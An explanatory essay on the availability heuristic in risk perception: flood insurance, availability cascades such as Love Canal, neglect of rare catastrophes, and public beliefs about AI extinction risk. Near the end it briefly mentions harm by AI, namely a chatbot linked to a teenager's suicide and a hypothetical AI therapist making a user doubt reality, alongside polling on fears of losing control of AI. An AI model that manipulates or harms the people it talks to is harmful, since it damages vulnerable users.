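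Places that had not flooded but shared a local television market with a flooded place also bought more insurance. Their increase was about a third as large as in flooded places and lasted about six years. Local stations in markets with a flood broadcast more than three times as many flood stories as stations elsewhere. Within a market, distance from the flood made no difference. People also did not respond more when the flooded county had a flood history like their own, although such a flood should have been better evidence of their own risk.

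A rise in insurance after a flood is not irrational in itself. On a standard model of learning, a homeowner estimates the yearly chance of a flood as

(floods observed + α) ÷ (years observed + α + β)

where α and β represent what the homeowner believed beforehand. As an illustration, take α = 1 and β = 19, a starting guess of 5%, and a record of two floods in fifty years. The estimate is 3 ÷ 70, or 4.3%. Another flood the next year raises it to 5.6%, and after ten further years without one it is still 4.9%. Gallagher found that a model of this kind predicts too small a jump and too slow a decline.

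He got a better fit by giving older years less weight. Each year's observation keeps only a fraction of its weight the following year. If that fraction is 0.8, fifty years of records carry the weight of about five, and a new flood raises the estimated chance of a flood from about 4% to 8%. Ten years later the estimate is back to 4.4%. Homeowners may have forgotten the old floods, or they may have moved in later and never known about them. The evidence on moving is mixed. Insurance coverage fell back faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers, but it did not jump more after a flood in counties with high migration.

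Gallagher accepts that availability would also explain the pattern. Forgetting and availability are compatible explanations here, because someone who judges by the floods that come to mind will also give old floods too little weight. The television result is better evidence for availability, since a careful learner would have paid more attention to relevant floods than to irrelevant ones. But nobody asked the homeowners what they remembered, and insurance companies, which earn money on each policy, may have advertised more after a flood.

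Another explanation is a federal rule that makes people who accept disaster aid hold flood insurance for three years. Carolyn Kousky argued in 2017 that most of the temporary rise comes from this rule. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, tested this in New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Inside the official flood zone, the increase vanished after three years, and the types of policy people had bought suggested that the aid rule had caused it. Just outside the zone, where about 30% of buildings within 250 metres had flooded, insurance also rose sharply but stayed high for about a decade. Petkov and Ortega think many people there had been flooded for the first time and changed their minds about the risk.

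The aid rule can't explain why people bought insurance after seeing someone else's flood on television, because they received no aid. But it may account for much of the rise and fall of insurance coverage in flooded places, which writers on availability have tended to attribute to memory. The lasting increase outside the flood zone is also evidence against the idea that the lesson of a disaster always fades, though people there may have kept renewing because their policies were cheap.

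### How a scare grows

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described availability cascades, in which one person's alarm frightens the next, whose alarm frightens others. If a plane crash frightens millions of people independently, that may be availability, but it isn't a cascade, because they aren't reacting to one another.

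An availability cascade usually begins with a salient event. People who know little about the danger take their neighbours' worry as evidence, which is reasonable for each of them individually. As more people talk about the danger, it becomes easier to recall and seems more widely accepted. Others have doubts but keep quiet or join in because they don't want to look callous. These informational and reputational pressures remove doubt from public discussion, so the examples people hear increasingly point to danger.

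Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start such a process "availability entrepreneurs". They may be activists, officials or companies, with selfish or unselfish motives. Environmental groups publicise toxic dumps to win tighter regulation, and corporations publicise huge damages awards to win limits on lawsuits. Politicians then find it risky to urge patience, and the laws they pass can outlast the scare.

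Their most detailed case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a disused canal where the Hooker Chemical Company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and the local press began printing frightening stories. Lois Gibbs, a housewife who read them in 1978, went door to door to organise protests. The health department gave residents test results without explaining them, and one mother took hers as proof that the chemicals had made her children sick.

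That August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and proposed moving pregnant women and children under two. Other families asked why their health mattered less. The governor, who was running for re-election, agreed to move the 239 families nearest the canal. In 1980 newspapers reported a leaked study that found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Other scientists later discredited the study. Residents held two federal officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Later that year Congress created the Superfund programme to clean up waste sites.

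By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to Superfund. Kuran and Sunstein argue that nobody had shown that Love Canal posed a significant risk, and that the money could have saved far more lives if spent on reducing smoking or improving diets. They cite a federal study of 6,000 samples that found no evidence of environmental contamination, and follow-up studies that found no abnormal trends in residents' health.

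Critics dispute the medical part of this account. According to CHEJ's *Love Canal* (2009), a guidebook from the organisation that Gibbs later founded, the state health department itself found in 1978 that the 239 nearest families had more reproductive problems and high levels of chemicals in their soil and air. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter, describes a study in which 12.1% of babies born to nearby homeowners had serious birth defects, against 6.2% in a comparison group. Scott (2008) reported that preliminary results from a long-running state study showed higher rates of birth defects and of bladder and kidney cancer. When the state published its findings the next year, Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* emphasised that former residents had slightly fewer cancers overall than other New Yorkers.

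The last two reports can both be right, because a group can have more kidney cancer without having more cancer in total. The early findings concerned people living right beside the canal, so the first evacuation may have been justified even if the second, much larger one was not. Since the families left, their later health can't show what staying would have done to them. Love Canal illustrates how alarm spreads, but the alarm there may have been partly justified. Kuran and Sunstein accept that readers may reject their reading of a particular case without rejecting the theory, and they say that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

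### Experts and public values

Kuran and Sunstein's remedies would mostly slow the government down. They want Congress to oversee risk policy as a whole, so that it weighs spending on one danger against spending on others, and they want agencies to use cost-benefit analysis and outside scientific review. They also propose more protection for civil servants from sudden public demands and a government website where anyone could look up the size of a risk. The website seems the weakest of these ideas, given how residents of Love Canal interpreted the health department's numbers.

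One objection to this research is that public fear may express values. Siddiqui, in *availability cascades*, gives the example of people who agree that death by shark attack is worse than death in a car crash. They may want to spend more on preventing shark attacks even though they know that cars kill more people. Kuran and Sunstein accept that numbers alone shouldn't set priorities. The objection is sound where people know the facts and still care more about one kind of death, but it doesn't excuse a mistaken belief about how many people a danger kills. Most real scares involve both values and mistaken beliefs. Parents at Love Canal, for example, may have been wrong about the chemicals but right to resent a risk that a company and a school board had imposed without asking them.

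Writers on risk applied availability to new technology as early as the 1970s, when biologists publicly debated the hazards of recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms. The dangers were hypothetical, but the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and the scientists who had raised the issue came under attack. More recently, the technology investor Marc Andreessen has promoted the theory of cascades. In *Availability Cascades*, he calls it the most important idea he has come across in twenty years and introduces it with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians alarm the public with mostly imaginary hobgoblins. The pressures that drive a cascade can also spread a well-founded warning, or enthusiasm for a product, so anyone who dismisses a fear as a cascade still has to show that the danger is small.

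## Unprecedented dangers and beliefs about AI

Lichtenstein and colleagues could check people's estimates against the number of Americans who had died. Nobody can do that for a kind of disaster that has never happened. The availability heuristic's predictions are also less obvious for such disasters, because people who can't remember any instance may neglect the danger, while people who have watched one in a film may exaggerate it. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) accept both possibilities. They write that events that come easily to mind push people towards excessive precautions, and that an "unavailability bias" leads people to neglect risks that bring nothing to mind. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction have used the heuristic to explain why others are complacent, and their critics have used it to explain the fear.

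### From floods to extinction

The best-known argument for neglect comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has warned for over two decades that the technology could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People rely on the availability heuristic, as in the letter study.
2. This distorts their judgment of dangers. People misjudge causes of death, and in a 1979 study by Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic their errors correlated at 0.85 and 0.89 with selective reporting in two newspapers.
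3. People treat the disasters they have experienced as the worst that can happen. Residents of flood plains prepare for floods like the recent ones. Once a dam has put an end to the regular small floods, they take fewer precautions, and the rare large flood then does so much damage that the yearly average goes up.
4. Humanity has never experienced an extinction event, so people may underestimate the risk of one.

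The large replication of the letter study and Pachur's work on dramatic deaths have weakened the first two premises since 2008. The third has held up better because it rests on how people on flood plains behave rather than on experiments about memory.

Yudkowsky cites no direct evidence for the fourth step, which is the one that matters for AI. People on a flood plain have seen small floods and fail to extrapolate far enough from them, but nobody has seen a smaller version of human extinction to extrapolate from. People might treat the worst wars and epidemics they know of as the upper limit, which would support Yudkowsky. They might instead use the simulation heuristic and judge the risk by how easily they can imagine the event. Whether they overestimate or underestimate it would then depend on which stories they know.

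The lack of a precedent is also sometimes good evidence of safety. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) describes how physicists assessed the fear that a particle accelerator might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into a small, dense ball. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon throughout its history without destroying it. Partly on that basis, a team at the European laboratory CERN put the risk at no more than 1 in 500 million a year, while a team at Brookhaven in the United States put the limit at 1 in 500,000. Advanced AI has had no comparable natural test, so the lack of past AI catastrophes is weak evidence about systems that nobody has built yet. Survivors would also see no past extinction even if the risk had been high, because extinction leaves nobody to remember it. The nearest thing to a precedent that Yudkowsky mentions is the eruption of the Toba volcano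 around 73,000 BCE, long before writing existed, which may have left only a few thousand people alive.

### Too strange to take seriously

Richard Posner, an American federal judge, argued in his book *Catastrophe* (2004) that governments neglect such dangers. In Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that never having seen a type of disaster is "a bad reason to ignore it". If a tsunami like the one of December 2004 kills 250,000 people once a century, he reasoned, it kills an average of 2,500 a year, which would justify a moderately priced warning system. In a talk summarised in Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), he partly blamed the neglect on an "imagination cost", because people find some hazards too weird to take seriously. AI was not among his main worries. As Parson notes, Posner set superintelligent machines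 aside because he thought they were decades of scientific advance away, a reason that has weakened a good deal since.

Posner also gave reasons unrelated to memory for why governments neglect rare disasters. Politicians will probably have left office before a once-in-a-century disaster happens, officials have too many risks to attend to, and small countries hope that large ones will pay. Governments would therefore neglect these disasters even if every voter judged the probabilities correctly, so their inaction is poor evidence for the availability heuristic.

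The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, uses that term for rare catastrophes that people misperceive and mismanage. He contrasts them with the tragedy of the commons, in which people deplete a shared resource such as a fishery, but societies can learn from experience and agree on limits. He had sketched the idea in slides for a conference, *Risk and Regulatory Policy* (2010). Ordinarily the public worries more than experts do about unusual dangers, because a recent crisis has made them easy to recall. For extreme dangers with no such crisis, Wiener thought experts would worry more than the public. His graph illustrates this hypothesis and plots no data. In an earlier review of Posner's book, Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, had noted the complication that people sometimes overstate rare risks they dread, as Slovic, Elke Weber and others had found.

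The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff doubted Posner's use of the research. In *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005), he pointed out that disaster films have already given the public vivid pictures of many catastrophes, and that people struggle with the probabilities instead. He also asked how anyone can know that society does too little about a risk whose size nobody knows. This is the main difficulty with the argument that people neglect such risks. Astronomers can track asteroids and calculate how often one will strike, so it makes sense to say that people underestimate the danger. There is no agreed figure for the risk from AI to compare people's estimates with.

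Cass Sunstein, who wrote about availability cascades with Kuran, has also used the heuristic to explain neglect of more familiar dangers. The abstract of *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* lists availability among several reasons why Americans after 11 September 2001 supported strong measures against terrorism but were relatively indifferent to climate change. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, published in The New Republic, he suggested that some people in New Orleans ignored warnings about Hurricane Katrina because they remembered earlier false alarms. On this account, people can neglect a danger either because they recall no examples of it or because they recall warnings that proved wrong.

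Each explanation is plausible, but together they illustrate Gigerenzer's complaint about vagueness. A writer can explain alarm by pointing to a vivid example, or calm by pointing to a missing or reassuring one. The legal arguments don't test the idea, which would require first finding out what comes to people's minds and then predicting their estimates from it, as Hertwig and colleagues did with deaths among acquaintances.

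### Killer robots on film

Most people had seen machines turn on their makers in films long before they used a chatbot, so it is easy to understand why some people think science fiction drives fears of AI. Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that both experts and ordinary citizens use the availability heuristic to draw on fiction when they face a new problem. He mentions the rapper Snoop Dogg, who wondered whether he was in a movie after hearing about a warning from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

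Zeckhauser and Sunstein give an example from nuclear power. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a narrowly avoided reactor catastrophe, came out in the same month of 1979 as the accident at the Three Mile Island plant. A presidential commission expected the accident to cause less than one case of cancer, but it turned public opinion against nuclear power so strongly that construction of new American plants stopped for 30 years. Zeckhauser and Sunstein say the film made a catastrophe "available" in people's minds. It may have done so, but nobody can separate the film's influence from that of the real accident.

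A frightening film might also affect people's views without making the event it depicts seem more likely. Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe an experiment in which people said what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. When the threat was only a $20 penalty, the medians were $1 and $18. People who dread an outcome seem to give little weight to its probability. Someone who wants strict laws after watching *The Terminator* may therefore be reacting to how horrible the outcome is, without thinking it especially probable.

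Yudkowsky agrees that films are a bad guide. In 2007 he complained that people kept bringing up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots when the subject was advanced AI, and he called this generalising from fictional evidence. Screenwriters choose whatever makes a good story, so a film is no evidence that machines will attack or that humans would beat them. In his 2008 chapter, he shares Heuer's worry about detailed scenarios. Business students about to travel to Bangkok offered an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but others offered only $7.44 for insurance on the entire trip, which included that flight. Detailed reassurances can mislead in the same way. If a technology is safe only if five separate things all go right, listing them may make it sound safer than it is.

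Fiction can also make a real concern easy to dismiss. According to WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), Posner warned that science fiction lulls people into underrating threats, because its catastrophes often fail to materialise. Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, reads Posner's book as saying that novels and films sometimes inflate the risks. Wiener's review supports the first view, saying that Hollywood makes asteroid collisions and other disasters look silly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, likewise argue that after enough killer robots and charismatic heroes, audiences may come to think of an AI takeover as something for superhero villains.

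Both effects could occur at once, so that people overrate the danger of a war with humanoid robots but underrate the danger from AI as a whole. A film shows one route to disaster, while the total risk includes every route, even those nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky notes that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several possible events will happen. If there were seven independent dangers with a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

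Survey evidence on the effect of films is limited and hard to interpret. In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have caused the opposition, but people already uneasy about such machines may also enjoy films about them, and age or an interest in technology could influence both. People can also oppose autonomous weapons on moral and political grounds without thinking that a robot uprising is likely.

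### Headlines and campaign messages

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers decide who sees what. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present problems. They ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the catastrophic headlines increased fears of catastrophe but did not reduce worries about biased decisions and lost jobs, which remained much stronger.

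The increase could have occurred because vivid scenarios make a danger seem more real, or because people learn from headlines about extinction that somebody thinks it is possible. The experiments were not designed to separate these explanations, but they do count against the idea that dramatic scenarios crowd out other concerns. Hoes summarised the result by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts the finding but criticises that label as inappropriate. The label implies that the worry comes from fiction, which the experiments did not test.

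Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to build public pressure for AI regulation, asked which warnings would move people to act. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

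Extinction's last place is surprising if films had made it the AI danger that people most readily fear. But the test measured what would prompt people to sign a petition or contact a politician, and someone can believe in a danger without thinking that a petition will help. The method also only compares messages with each other, so the message in last place may still have had an effect. Vivid messages didn't always do well either. A short story about an AI therapist who made a user doubt what was real did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health.

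Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages are weak partly because people have no personal experience to relate them to. They acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though no full nuclear war had ever taken place. They answer that audiences knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. This is reasonable, but it also shows how easy it is to find a precedent after the fact. Someone explaining why people fear AI could point to smaller AI failures in the same way.

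### What changed after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and AI became a constant subject of news and conversation. If people then worried more merely because AI had become salient, their concern should have risen with news coverage and fallen as coverage declined, much as flood insurance take-up rose and then fell in Gallagher's data. Their concern should also have depended more on how dramatic an event was than on how much anyone could learn from it. If people were responding to evidence, their views should have changed most after informative events and stayed changed after coverage declined.

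ChatGPT gave the public new information, because anyone could now see that a machine could converse and write. A month earlier, this had been speculation for most people. In November 2021, 37% of Americans surveyed by the Pew Research Center were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and had risen to 52% by the summer of 2023. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025.

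Concern did not meaningfully decline over two years, which counts against a short-lived scare. Salience could still explain it, because news coverage continued and people who use a chatbot every day are reminded of AI even without the news. The delay also makes it hard to attribute the rise to ChatGPT alone, because by the summer of 2023 Americans had also heard about more capable models and public warnings from leading researchers. The survey question measures overall feeling, so it doesn't distinguish worry about cheating in schools from worry about extinction.

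Opinion on extinction and loss of control seems to have changed less. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls between 2023 and 2025 were concerned about losing control of AI, with no strong evidence of growth. Prominent warnings, including an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and a statement on extinction risk signed by leading researchers, led to hardly any searches for "AI extinction". These findings are a problem for the view that publicity alone creates the fear. They are also hard to reconcile with the idea that most people ignore the danger because it has no precedent, although expressing concern in a poll takes no effort.

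Searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to availability and suggest that such stories make people think these deaths are more common than they are, but they did not measure how common people thought the deaths were. In their survey two months before the story, 52% of parents were already worried about their children forming a friendship with an AI, and 69% about a romantic relationship. The story may mainly have led people who were already worried to demand action. Many people also learned from it that a chatbot could play a part in a suicide.

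A better test would be to ask the same people for probability estimates before, during and several months after a burst of coverage, and to ask which examples came to mind. If salience drives the estimates, they should follow the examples people recall and fade as those examples are forgotten. People who learned something from the coverage should be able to keep their estimates even after they forget the news story.

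### Where a belief comes from

Even if such a test showed that fear of AI comes from films, it would not follow that AI is safe. Philosophers call rejecting a belief because of its origin the genetic fallacy. Many people first heard of asteroid impacts from a Bruce Willis film, but the danger is real. Parson gives an estimate of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year on average, nearly all of them from the largest and rarest impacts.

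The origin of a belief still matters to how far one should trust it. If watching *The Terminator* would have made someone afraid of AI whether or not AI was dangerous, that fear is not evidence of danger. Discovering this removes a bad reason for the belief without giving a reason to believe the opposite, and the person may have better reasons to be afraid.

Yudkowsky's argument has the same limit. If people are calm about extinction only because it has never happened, their calm is not evidence of safety, but this bias doesn't make extinction likely. Estimating the danger requires looking at what AI systems can do, how they behave in tests, and whether their developers can control them.
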